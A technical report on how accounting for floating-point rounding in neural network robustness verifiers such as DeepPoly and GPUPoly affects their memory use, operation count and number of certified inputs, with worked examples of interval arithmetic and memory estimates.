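# The cost of floating-point soundness in neural network robustness certification

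## Robustness certificates and rounding error

A robustness certificate is a computed proof that no small change to an input alters a neural network's answer. Programs called verifiers produce these proofs, most often for image classifiers. Verifiers and networks both use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results to a fixed number of digits, and a proof that ignores this rounding can be false. A verifier can account for rounding, usually by computing with intervals instead of single numbers, but this requires more memory, arithmetic and time, and the verifier can certify fewer inputs.

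### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image (an adversarial perturbation) could change a network's prediction, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such perturbations as small but intentionally worst-case, which distinguishes them from ordinary noise.

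Most verifiers measure the size of a perturbation with the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate. The L∞ ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε. A robustness certificate for x at radius ε is a claim, produced by a verifier, that the network assigns every input in this ball the same class as x.

Checking the inputs one by one is infeasible because there are too many. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the GPUPoly verifier, gives the example of a colour image with 3,072 pixel values. If each value can stay the same or change by 1/255 in either direction, there are already 3³⁰⁷² possible images. Exact reasoning is also computationally hard. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and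 colleagues, 2025) notes that the decision problem is NP-complete for the most popular architectures. Verifiers for large networks therefore over-approximate by computing a set that contains every output the network could produce on the ball of allowed inputs, and usually some outputs it could not. If every output in the set favours the same class, the verifier issues a certificate. Otherwise it gives no verdict, even though the network may be robust there.

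### Bound propagation

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which GPUPoly later adapted to run on graphics processors. DeepPoly works through the network layer by layer and gives each neuron a lower and an upper numerical bound, as well as a lower and an upper bound written as linear expressions in earlier neurons.

An affine layer computes weighted sums plus constants, so its linear bounds are exact: the lower and upper expressions are both the weighted sum itself. The activation function ReLU, which returns max(0, x), needs more care. Suppose the verifier already knows that x lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, ReLU returns x unchanged, and if u ≤ 0 it returns zero, so both cases are exact as well. When l < 0 < u, the function has a bend inside the range, and DeepPoly encloses it between two straight lines:

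λx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with λ equal to 0 or 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The upper bound holds at negative x because the line is never below zero on the range, and at non-negative x because the inequality reduces to x ≤ u. For the lower line, DeepPoly uses whichever λ leaves the smaller area between the two lines, which is 0 when u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise.

Back-substitution makes linear bounds useful by rewriting a bound on a neuron layer by layer until it depends only on the network's inputs. To keep an upper bound valid, the verifier replaces each earlier neuron with its upper expression where the coefficient is positive and its lower expression where the coefficient is negative. For a lower bound, it does the opposite. Once only inputs remain, it substitutes their largest or smallest values by the same rule.

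Müller and colleagues write the computationally intensive part of this process as a matrix product. One matrix holds the current coefficients, with a row for each neuron under analysis and a column for each neuron of layer k. Multiplying it by the weight matrix of layer k gives the coefficients over layer k − 1. Each entry of the result is a sum of products, so the basic operation is the multiply-add, a × b + c. The whole analysis takes on the order of n²N³ operations for n affine layers of at most N neurons each.

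In the last step, the verifier computes a lower bound on each margin, the score of the expected class minus the score of a rival. It treats the margin as one more neuron and finds the bound by back-substitution. If the bound is positive for every rival, no input in the ball can change the class.

### A worked example

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two neurons per layer and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The table splits each hidden neuron into its weighted sum and its ReLU.

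| Neuron | Linear bounds | Numerical bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₃ = x₁ + x₂ | exact | [−2, 2] |
| x₄ = x₁ − x₂ | exact | [−2, 2] |
| x₅ = max(0, x₃) | 0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x₆ = max(0, x₄) | 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x₇ = x₅ + x₆ | exact | [0, 3] |
| x₈ = x₅ − x₆ | exact | [−2, 2] |
| x₉ = max(0, x₇) | x₉ = x₇ | [0, 3] |
| x₁₀ = max(0, x₈) | 0 ≤ x₁₀ ≤ 0.5x₈ + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x₁₁ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | exact | [1, 5.5] |
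| x₁₂ = x₁₀ | exact | [0, 2] |

Take the upper bound on x₇. Adding the numerical upper bounds of x₅ and x₆ gives 2 + 2 = 4. Back-substitution does better. Replacing x₅ and x₆ by their upper expressions gives 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2, and replacing x₃ and x₄ in turn gives 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2. The x₂ terms cancel and leave x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. (The true maximum is 2; the straight lines around ReLU account for the rest.)

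The certificate depends on the same cancellation. The numerical bounds of the outputs x₁₁ and x₁₂ overlap, and subtracting one range from the other puts the margin x₁₁ − x₁₂ anywhere between −1 and 5.5, which doesn't show which output is larger. As a linear expression, the margin is x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 − x₁₀, which simplifies to x₉ + 1. Since x₉ equals x₇ and x₇ is at least 0, the margin is at least 1, so the network gives the first class on the whole square of inputs.

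Every number in this example is a small multiple of a quarter, and a computer stores and adds such numbers without error. The weights of a trained network are also floating-point numbers, but their products and sums usually need more digits than the format holds, so the computer must round them.

### Floating-point numbers

A binary floating-point number has the form M × 2^(e − p + 1), where p is the precision in binary digits, M is an integer of magnitude below 2^p, and the exponent e lies in a fixed range. As Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023) explain in *Floating-point arithmetic*, the IEEE 754 standard requires addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to return the exact result, rounded. The standard applies the same rule to the fused multiply-add, which computes ab + c with a single rounding.

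Under rounding to nearest, each operation returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u = 2^(−p), as long as the result is neither too large nor too close to zero for the format.

| Format | Bits stored | Precision p | Unit roundoff u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| float16 | 16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| float32 | 32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
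| float64 | 64 | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Mainstream machine-learning libraries use float32 by default.

Directed rounding always rounds in a fixed direction instead of to the nearest floating-point number. Rounding down returns the largest floating-point number that does not exceed the exact result, and rounding up returns the smallest one that is not below it. The relative error can then reach 2u, twice the limit for rounding to nearest, but its sign is known in advance.

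Floating-point addition is not associative because every intermediate result is rounded, so the order of operations can change the sum. In float64, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The discrepancy here is about 10⁻¹⁶, but it can be as large as the answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Evaluated from left to right, the result is 1 in float64 but 0 in float32, where 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴.

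A general bound covers both examples. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses the standard result that the computed sum of n products differs from the exact sum by at most γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny term for results near zero. The bound holds for any order of summation. With 1,000 products in float32, γₙ is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Since the error scales with the size of the terms and not the size of their sum, it matters most where large terms cancel. Back-substitution succeeded in the worked example because terms cancelled.

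### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges that are certain to contain the true value. For two intervals [a, b] and [c, d], the rules are:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

Multiplying an interval [a, b] by a single number w takes only two products. The result is [wa, wb] if w is non-negative and [wb, wa] if w is negative.

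A computer must also round the endpoints, and rounding to nearest can break the guarantee. Suppose a machine keeps one significant decimal digit and adds [0.2, 0.3] to [0.07, 0.08]. The exact answer is [0.27, 0.38]. Rounding to nearest gives [0.3, 0.4], which leaves out 0.27. Rounding the lower end down and the upper end up gives [0.2, 0.4], which is wider than necessary but contains every possible sum. Interval arithmetic on floating-point hardware therefore relies on directed rounding throughout.

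### Two places where rounding enters

Murray separates the rounding in the certifier's own computation from the rounding in the network's execution. The two call for different guarantees.

Rounding in the verifier can make a mathematically correct bound unsound. For example, the upper line for ReLU with l = −1 and u = 2 has a slope and a constant term that are both 2/3, which binary floating point cannot represent exactly. The nearest float64 number is slightly smaller. With both values rounded, the line at x = 2 equals 2 − 2⁻⁵³, which is about 10⁻¹⁶ below ReLU's true value of 2. A large network has many such lines, and back-substitution repeatedly multiplies and adds their coefficients, so these errors can accumulate. Singh and colleagues state that DeepPoly's rules, which are sound in real arithmetic, become unsound in floating point if the verifier does not account for its rounding errors.

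Execution rounding occurs when the deployed network processes an input, and it would remain even if the verifier made no errors. Manino and colleagues give the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x grows. In float32, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. A proof that relied on SoftSign never decreasing would therefore not hold for the program, even though it would be correct for the mathematical function.

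A verifier has real-arithmetic soundness if it accounts for its own rounding and its certificates hold for the network computed without rounding. It has execution soundness if its certificates hold for the network as it runs in a stated number format and a stated class of summation orders. Szász and colleagues call these theoretical and practical soundness and state each as a condition on the margins. The theoretical condition requires the exact margins to be non-negative at every point of the ball. The practical condition covers only inputs that the format can represent, but it requires non-negative margins for every result the machine might return, since parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

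A network can be robust in exact arithmetic but not as executed, or the other way around. For example, rounding can turn a slightly negative margin into zero, so the executed network may pass where the exact one fails. As Szász and colleagues point out, running the verifier in exact arithmetic determines only whether the exact network is robust, unless the deployed network also computes exactly. The risk to users is a false certificate, which certifies an input even though the executed network gives a different class nearby, and researchers have constructed several.

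### The price of soundness

The usual remedy, used in both DeepPoly and GPUPoly, is to replace each number in the linear bounds with an interval coefficient, a pair of floating-point numbers that encloses the true value. The verifier then needs more memory to store the coefficients and more floating-point operations to combine them. It may also take longer to run, though running time need not grow in proportion to the number of operations. It also certifies fewer inputs, because wider intervals lower the computed bound on the margin, and an input is no longer certified if its bound falls below zero. This lowers verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified robust.

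Müller and colleagues write that floating-point soundness in GPUPoly "doubles the memory requirement and more than doubles" the operation count. This report examines that claim, which does not include the exact increase in operations or any figures for running time or lost certificates.

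## How verifiers replace numbers with intervals

Interval coefficients come from the analysis of flight software. Miné (2004), in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors*, wanted to prove that a control program never overflows or divides by zero, which requires a bound on every floating-point variable. Interval arithmetic provides bounds, but it loses the relations between variables because it keeps only a range for each. For example, if Z = X − 0.25X and X is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 0.25] from [0, 1] and gets [−0.25, 1], although the exact answer lies between 0 and 0.75. An analyser could find the tighter range by simplifying the expression to 0.75X, but that isn't valid in floating point, where every operation rounds.

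### Interval linear forms

Miné's solution was to rewrite the expression over the real numbers, where algebra is valid, and to put the rounding into the coefficients. The result is an interval linear form:

[a, b] + [a₁, b₁]x₁ + … + [aₙ, bₙ]xₙ

The form's coefficients are intervals with floating-point ends, so for given values of the variables, the form evaluates to an interval instead of a single number. To add two forms, the analyser adds their matching coefficients. To multiply a form by an interval, it multiplies every coefficient by that interval. Both operations use directed rounding.

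The analyser also widens the form to allow for rounding in the program under analysis. If the program adds Y and Z in float32, the relative error is at most 2⁻²³ in any rounding mode, so the form for the sum is

[1 − 2⁻²³, 1 + 2⁻²³](Y + Z) + [−η, η],

where η is a tiny constant that covers results close to zero. A coefficient can carry a rounding error in this way because changing it by some small fraction changes the whole term by the same fraction. With this method, X − 0.25X becomes a very narrow interval around 0.75, times X, plus or minus a tiny constant. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* describes the step as a move from a deterministic semantics over floating-point numbers to a nondeterministic one over the reals. Miné proves that the form, evaluated at the true values of the variables, contains whatever the program computes, provided that the analysis finds no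 possible overflow or division by zero.

Some expressions have no linear form. For example, the product of two linear forms is quadratic, so Miné replaces one factor with the interval of values it can take. The result is sound, but it no longer depends on the variables in that factor. DeepPoly later falls back on a constant in a similar way.

Miné tested linear forms on a 132,000-line avionics program. Plain interval analysis took 27 minutes and raised 922 alarms about possible errors. With linear forms, the analysis took 67 minutes and raised 825 alarms. When two richer analyses that take these forms as input were added, it took 76 minutes and raised six.

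### One bound, many polyhedra

A linear inequality in two variables describes a half-plane. If a coefficient is an interval, the inequality describes many half-planes, one for each value in the interval. Chen, Miné and Cousot (2008), in *A Sound Floating-Point Polyhedra Abstract Domain*, count a point as satisfying such an inequality if at least one choice of coefficients makes it true. One of their examples is [0, 2]x + y ≤ 2. Choosing 0 gives y ≤ 2, and choosing 2 gives 2x + y ≤ 2. The point (−10, 5) satisfies the interval inequality because it satisfies the second of these, even though it violates the first.

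With exact arithmetic, DeepPoly's linear bounds on all the neurons together describe one polyhedron, which contains every combination of values the neurons can take. With interval coefficients, each choice of numbers from the intervals gives a different polyhedron, so GPUPoly's bounds describe a set of polyhedra, as Müller and colleagues write. The set includes the polyhedron that exact arithmetic would have produced, but the computation does not determine which one it is, so a sound verifier has to account for all of them.

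### DeepZ

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, used interval coefficients in a neural network verifier called DeepZ. It writes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, called noise symbols, each of which lies between −1 and 1:

x = [α₀, β₀] + [α₁, β₁]ε₁ + … + [αₚ, βₚ]εₚ

Two neurons that contain the same symbol vary together, which preserves the relation between them. Suppose the input x of a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. DeepZ encloses the function between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the gap between them:

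output = λx + μ + με_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Floating-point numbers usually can't represent λ and μ exactly, so DeepZ stores each as a pair of values, one rounded down and one rounded up. Following Miné, it also adds error values, because the order of floating-point additions can change the result.

DeepZ works forwards from the inputs. At an affine layer it multiplies the coefficients by the weights and adds the results, with no need to choose between a lower and an upper expression. It verified networks with more than 88,000 hidden units within a few minutes.

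### ReLU and affine steps in DeepPoly

In the floating-point version of DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues turn each neuron's lower and upper expressions into interval linear forms. Each form evaluates to an interval, and the verifier uses the smallest value of the lower expression and the largest value of the upper one.

Most of the ReLU step needs no rounding, because its coefficients are 0 or 1. The exception is the upper line for l < 0 < u, which needs intervals for its slope ψ and intercept μ:

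[ψ⁻, ψ⁺] = u ⊘ (u ⊖ l)

[μ⁻, μ⁺] = (−l ⊗ u) ⊘ (u ⊖ l)

The circled symbols stand for interval operations with directed rounding.

Smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh cause more trouble. DeepPoly sometimes uses a straight line through two points of the curve as an upper bound, and rounding can make this line cross the curve. Singh and colleagues report that this happens frequently for small perturbations. DeepPoly detects these cases and replaces the upper and lower lines with constants, which are the function's values at the two ends of its input range, rounded outwards.

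An affine layer adds no width at first, because the network's weights are already floating-point numbers. Width builds up during back-substitution, as the verifier multiplies these weights by the ReLU intervals and rounds every product and sum. At each step it looks at the interval coefficient of an earlier neuron xⱼ and applies one of three rules:

| Interval coefficient of xⱼ | For a lower bound, replace xⱼ with | For an upper bound, replace xⱼ with |
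| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere negative | its lower expression | its upper expression |
| Nowhere positive | its upper expression | its lower expression |
| Zero strictly inside | nothing: the whole term becomes its smallest possible value | nothing: the whole term becomes its largest possible value |

### One step in three-digit arithmetic

Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits, and the input x of a ReLU lies in [−2, 1]. The exact upper line has slope 1/3 and intercept 2/3. The machine stores them as [0.333, 0.334] and [0.666, 0.667].

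The next neuron multiplies the ReLU's output by a weight of 0.7. The weight is positive, so an upper bound on this neuron uses the ReLU's upper line. The new slope runs from 0.7 × 0.333 = 0.2331, rounded down to 0.233, to 0.7 × 0.334 = 0.2338, rounded up to 0.234. The intercept becomes [0.466, 0.467] in the same way, and the upper expression is

[0.233, 0.234]x + [0.466, 0.467].

At x = 1 its largest value is 0.234 + 0.467 = 0.701. The true value and the exact line are both 0.7 there, so the extra 0.001 comes entirely from rounding. Rounding to nearest would have given 0.233 + 0.467 = 0.700, which is correct only because the errors in the slope and the intercept happen to cancel.

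Storing one number per coefficient and always rounding it up can produce an invalid upper bound, because a larger slope lowers the line wherever x is negative. At the other end of the range, x = −2, the neuron's true value is 0, but the line with both coefficients rounded up gives 0.234 × (−2) + 0.467 = −0.001, which is too low. The interval form uses the smaller slope there and gives 0.233 × (−2) + 0.467 = 0.001, which is a valid upper bound.

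In float32, the corresponding interval around 1/3 is only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ wide. But the verifier repeats this step for every coefficient in every layer, and the widths of the factors carry over into each product.

### When the interval contains zero

In exact arithmetic the verifier needs only the first two rules, because a single number can't be both positive and negative. Suppose the coefficient of xⱼ is [−0.001, 0.001] and the verifier is computing a lower bound. The sign of the true coefficient is unknown, so neither expression for xⱼ is certain to give a valid bound. DeepPoly instead multiplies the coefficient interval by the numerical bounds of xⱼ and keeps the smallest result as a constant.

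This constant is valid for every coefficient in the interval and every value of xⱼ, but the bound no longer captures how xⱼ depends on earlier neurons. Later substitutions therefore cannot cancel this term against others, and the verifier in effect uses the worst value of xⱼ regardless of the values in the rest of the network.

In the earlier worked example, the margin was x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 − x₁₀, and the two x₁₀ terms cancelled exactly. Suppose rounding had left x₁₀ with the coefficient [−0.001, 0.001]. Since x₁₀ lies between 0 and 2, the third rule would replace the term with −0.002, and the lower bound on the margin would fall from 1 to 0.998. With a coefficient of [−0.5, 0.5], the rule would replace the term with −1, and the bound would fall to 0, which is too low for a certificate.

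The loss therefore grows with the width of the interval and the range of the neuron. A single narrow interval causes little loss, but the cancellation that makes DeepPoly's bounds tight also produces the near-zero coefficients that trigger the rule.

### Two devices in GPUPoly

GPUPoly applies the same construction to the matrix products of back-substitution, storing the current coefficients as intervals and the network weights as ordinary numbers. Standard matrix libraries don't round the two ends of an interval in opposite directions, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own multiply-add.

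DeepPoly's published formulas specify directed rounding but contain no separate term for errors in the network's execution. GPUPoly has a device for each kind of error. In a poster about the verifier, Müller and colleagues prescribe directed rounding and interval arithmetic for errors in GPUPoly's own computations. To cover execution rounding, they replace each term of a sum with the next representable number. Murray, who examined the source code, describes how the two fit together in a multiply-add:

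1. GPUPoly computes the products of the interval ends, rounded to nearest, and takes the smallest for the lower end and the largest for the upper end.
2. It pushes the lower product down to the next representable number and the upper product up to the next one.
3. It adds these to the running totals, rounding the lower total down and the upper total up.

The push in the second step is large enough to cover the rounding error in any single product. In any rounding mode, a machine returns either the representable number nearest to the exact product or one of that number's two neighbours, and the widened range contains all three. The push changes a number by between one and two unit roundoffs, relative to its size. As in Miné's forms, a relative change to a coefficient represents a relative error in the network's term.

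GPUPoly makes no extra allowance for the network's additions. Murray explains that the third step can cover them because, if the network adds the same numbers in the same order, its rounded sum lies between the sum rounded down and the sum rounded up. Müller and colleagues claim that the certificate also covers every other order, and Murray assumes that it does.

In the three-digit example, the push widens the slope from [0.233, 0.234] to [0.232, 0.235] and the intercept from [0.466, 0.467] to [0.465, 0.468]. Evaluating the slope term at x = 1 involves another product, so GPUPoly would push 0.235 up to 0.236. The upper bound is then 0.236 + 0.468 = 0.704, compared with 0.701 under directed rounding alone.

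The size of the push depends on the format in which GPUPoly runs. An analysis in float32 or float64 allows for the errors of a network executed in that same format. Murray notes that the usual front end always supplies float64 data, so by default the certificates concern float64 execution, even though most networks run in float32. The size of Miné's error terms depends instead on the format of the program under analysis, and the analyser can compute in any format.

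### Solvers outside the guarantee

DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly all belong to ERAN, a toolset from the ETH Zurich SRI Lab. The lab describes ERAN as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the linear and mixed-integer solver behind two of its analyses, RefineZono and RefinePoly. These analyses use the solver to tighten the bounds from DeepZ and DeepPoly.

A linear programming solver finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. A mixed-integer solver also restricts some variables to whole numbers, so it can represent whether each ReLU is on or off. Chen and colleagues point out that most advanced linear solvers compute in floating point and return approximate solutions, which may miss the optimum or violate the constraints. If a solver reports a smallest margin of 0.000001 when the true minimum is slightly negative, the verifier issues a certificate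 that doesn't hold.

The exception also affects some runs that start with DeepZ or DeepPoly. ERAN's complete verification setting, which aims to settle every case, passes the bounds from the chosen analysis to the mixed-integer solver. The interval coefficients still make those initial bounds sound, but the final answer also depends on the solver.

For linear programs, there is a cheap repair. Suppose the task is to minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, with every variable in a known range. The solver also returns a vector y of multipliers, one for each constraint and none of them positive. If y were exact, Aᵀy would equal c. Chen and colleagues compute the discrepancy r = Aᵀy − c in interval arithmetic and use the inequality

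cᵀx = yᵀAx − rᵀx ≥ yᵀb − rᵀx.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the known ranges is a guaranteed lower bound. It holds however inaccurate y is, so solver errors make the bound looser but not invalid.

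## Memory: where the doubling comes from

An interval coefficient takes up two floating-point numbers instead of one, so the memory needed for coefficients doubles. The rest of what a verifier keeps in memory is unaffected, so the total grows according to the share that coefficients occupy.

### What back-substitution stores

To cross layer k, back-substitution multiplies the coefficient matrix M, which has a row for each neuron under analysis, by the layer's weight matrix F:

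Mₖ₋₁ = Mₖ × Fₖ

In GPUPoly, only the entries of M are intervals.

If M has R rows and D columns and each number takes b bytes, M takes R × D × b bytes with ordinary coefficients and 2 × R × D × b with intervals. The factor is exactly two as long as both ends of the interval use the same format as the number they replace. They do in GPUPoly, whose source code, printed by Murray, represents an interval as a low and a high value of one type. (A midpoint and a radius in that format would also take two numbers.)

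The verifier's other data grow less or not at all:

| Stored data | Amount | Growth with intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficients (M) | one per pair of neurons | doubles |
| Constant terms of the bounds | one per row of M | doubles |
| ReLU slopes and intercepts | a few per neuron | at most doubles |
| Numerical bounds | two per neuron | none, since they are already pairs |
| Network weights (F) | fixed by the network | none |

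The coefficients and the weights are usually the only large items. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a rough model of peak memory for CROWN, a bound-propagation method similar to DeepPoly. If a network has d layers of h neurons each, and C coefficient matrices are in memory at once, the verifier needs room for about (d + C)h² numbers. Their model assumes ordinary coefficients. With intervals the total becomes (d + 2C)h², which is larger by a factor of

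1 + C/(d + C).

For four layers, this factor is 1.2 with one coefficient matrix in memory and 1.5 with four. It approaches two only when the coefficients far outnumber the weights.

In convolutional networks, total memory very nearly doubles because the coefficients can take far more memory than the weights. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so it has few weights for its size. A layer with 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, which take 0.3 MB in float64, while its coefficients can take gigabytes.

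### An example layer

The sizes in this example are calculated, not measured. A convolutional layer with 32 by 32 positions and 64 channels has 65,536 neurons. If an earlier layer is the same size and the verifier stores a coefficient for every pair of neurons in the two layers, M has 65,536² entries, or about 4.3 billion. They take up 34 GB in float64 and 69 GB as float64 intervals. The graphics processor (GPU) that Müller and colleagues used, an Nvidia V100, has 16 GB of memory, so the matrix wouldn't fit even without intervals.

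M is this large because DeepPoly needs numerical bounds on every hidden neuron, so it starts a back-substitution from every layer. The last back-substitution, which bounds the margins of a ten-class network, has only nine rows. Over the same layer of 65,536 neurons, it takes 4.7 MB, or 9.4 MB with intervals. Müller and colleagues contrast starting from every layer with backpropagation, the backward pass used in training, which usually starts only from the last layer. Intermediate layers typically have orders of magnitude more neurons than the last layer.

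The doubling hardly matters in small networks. The image classifiers that Murray took from earlier work have at most 512 neurons in a hidden layer and 3,072 inputs, so M has at most 1.6 million entries, which take 25 MB as float64 intervals.

### Dependence sets

For a convolutional network, most entries of the 34 GB matrix would be zero, at least in the first few steps. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small window of the previous layer, so after one step its bound can involve only the neurons in that window. After another step, the bound can involve only the neurons that feed into those. Müller and colleagues call the neurons that can appear after m steps the m-th dependence set, and GPUPoly stores coefficients only for them.

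The set is a block of W by W positions that includes every channel. W starts at 1, for the neuron itself. Crossing a convolution with filter width f and stride s (the distance the filter moves between positions) changes it to

Wₘ₊₁ = (Wₘ − 1) × s + f.

The first and last filters in the block start (Wₘ − 1) × s positions apart, and the last one covers f positions. With 3-by-3 filters and a stride of 1, W grows from 1 to 3, then 5, then 7. After three convolutions, each neuron has 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 coefficients instead of 65,536.

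For the example layer, M grows as follows:

| Convolutions crossed | W | Coefficients per neuron | M in float64 | M as float64 intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 576 | 0.3 GB | 0.6 GB |
| 3 | 7 | 3,136 | 1.6 GB | 3.3 GB |
| 5 | 11 | 7,744 | 4.1 GB | 8.1 GB |
| 10 | 21 | 28,224 | 14.8 GB | 29.6 GB |
| 16 or more | 32 (whole layer) | 65,536 | 34 GB | 69 GB |

These figures ignore the edges of the image, where part of the block would fall outside the layer.

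After three convolutions, the dependence set makes M about 21 times smaller, which far outweighs the doubling. The saving shrinks with depth and disappears once the block covers the whole layer. Larger strides make this happen after fewer layers. With a stride of 2 at every layer, W would go from 1 to 3, 7 and 15.

The verifier also has to keep the old M in memory while it computes the new one from it. If a 16 GB card held nothing else, both versions of M would fit for the first seven convolutions with float64 numbers, but only for the first five with float64 intervals.

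GPUPoly doesn't need to store the position of each coefficient. It finds the corner of the block by multiplying the neuron's coordinates by the strides crossed so far, and the rest of the block follows in order. The older CPU version of DeepPoly stores a neuron index with every coefficient. Dense blocks also suit a GPU better because it can process them as ordinary matrix products.

Residual networks, in which the computation splits into two branches and later rejoins, need extra memory. GPUPoly substitutes backwards through each branch separately and adds the two sets of interval coefficients where the branches meet, so it has to store one set while it computes the other.

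Müller and colleagues report that standard GPU algorithms, which don't exploit this structure, run out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. They excluded CROWN-FULL, a method with the same precision as DeepPoly, from their comparison because its GPU implementation ran out of memory on most of their networks. That implementation uses standard matrix libraries and doesn't store its coefficients as intervals, so for large convolutional networks, storing the zeros can be a bigger problem than storing intervals.

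### Bytes per coefficient

The factor of two compares an interval with a single number in the same format. A verifier that adopts intervals may also change format:

| Coefficient | Bytes | Example M after three convolutions | Example M over the whole layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| float32 number | 4 | 0.8 GB | 17 GB |
| float64 number | 8 | 1.6 GB | 34 GB |
| float32 interval | 8 | 1.6 GB | 34 GB |
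| float64 interval | 16 | 3.3 GB | 69 GB |

Moving from float32 numbers to float64 intervals multiplies the size of M by four. Float32 intervals would only double it, but they certified almost nothing on four of the five networks in Murray's tests.

The fourfold increase is the relevant one for α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list it as running in "32-bit or 64-bit floating point" and don't name a default, but it is built on PyTorch, which uses float32 unless the user chooses otherwise. GPUPoly, by contrast, runs on float64 intervals by default.

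Competition teams could choose among machines of equal cost, including one with a 16 GB V100 and one with a 24 GB A10G. All four teams that used a GPU machine, including the winners, chose the A10G. On that card, a 6 GB float32 coefficient matrix would fill the memory if its entries were stored as float64 intervals.

PyRAT, which came third, is the only entrant that the report describes as floating-point sound. Its team chose a machine with 256 GB of main memory and no GPU, although PyRAT can use one. Two other teams made the same choice, so memory may not have been the reason.

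### When memory runs out

GPUPoly first reduces the number of rows. If the range of a ReLU's input doesn't have zero strictly inside it, DeepPoly's bounds for that ReLU are already exact, so more back-substitution can't improve them. GPUPoly therefore starts with a quick pass of interval arithmetic through the network to get a first range for every neuron. It then builds a smaller matrix from only the rows of neurons whose ranges have zero strictly inside them, and keeps a list of those rows' original positions. As back-substitution tightens the ranges, GPUPoly checks them again and drops more rows.

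The saving depends on how many neurons in the network are unsettled, and training for provable robustness leaves relatively few. If one neuron in ten were unsettled in the example layer, M after three convolutions would take 0.33 GB as intervals instead of 3.3 GB.

If the remaining rows still don't fit, GPUPoly processes them in chunks, one at a time. This doesn't change the bounds, because each new row depends only on the corresponding old row and the weights. Only one chunk then has to fit in memory, so storing intervals requires more passes instead of more memory.

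Suppose the block in the example has grown to cover the whole layer, no rows have dropped out, and all 16 GB are free for coefficients. A row takes 0.52 MB as float64 numbers and 1.05 MB as intervals, and the card must hold both the old and new versions of each row during the step. It has room for about 15,000 rows of float64 numbers or 7,600 rows of intervals, so the step takes five passes with float64 numbers and nine with intervals.

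Splitting the rows adds no multiply-adds, but each pass has to read the weights again, and very small chunks may leave part of the GPU idle. The effect of intervals on running time depends on the size of the matrix. They add no passes if the whole matrix still fits in memory, and nearly double the number of passes if it was already several times too large.

Müller and colleagues ran GPUPoly, which supports dependence sets, row removal and chunking, on a 34-layer residual network with 967,000 neurons, using a 16 GB GPU.

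### Memory limits in current verifiers

GPU memory is a constraint even without intervals. The standard implementation of auto_LiRPA, the library underneath α,β-CROWN, must fit the weights and coefficient matrices on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin, who worked on auto_LiRPA, tested a network with 4,096 inputs and a hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The weights between the two take about 4 GB in float32. Running CROWN on a batch of 2,048 inputs used a peak of 26.8 GB on a 48 GB card. If float32 intervals doubled everything except the weights, the peak would reach about 49 GB, roughly the card's capacity. This is an upper estimate, since the inputs and some other data wouldn't grow.

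Vorobyov and Ilyushin then split both the weights and the coefficients across two GPUs, which reduced peak memory to 13.5 GB on each. A second GPU could therefore roughly make up for the doubling, but their method loosens the bounds in deeper networks. It uses plain interval arithmetic for some intermediate bounds to limit communication between the GPUs. On competition networks of width 256, the bounds moved by up to 5.6 at the middle of the three depths tested and by up to 792 at the greatest depth. They remained valid in real arithmetic but were much less precise.

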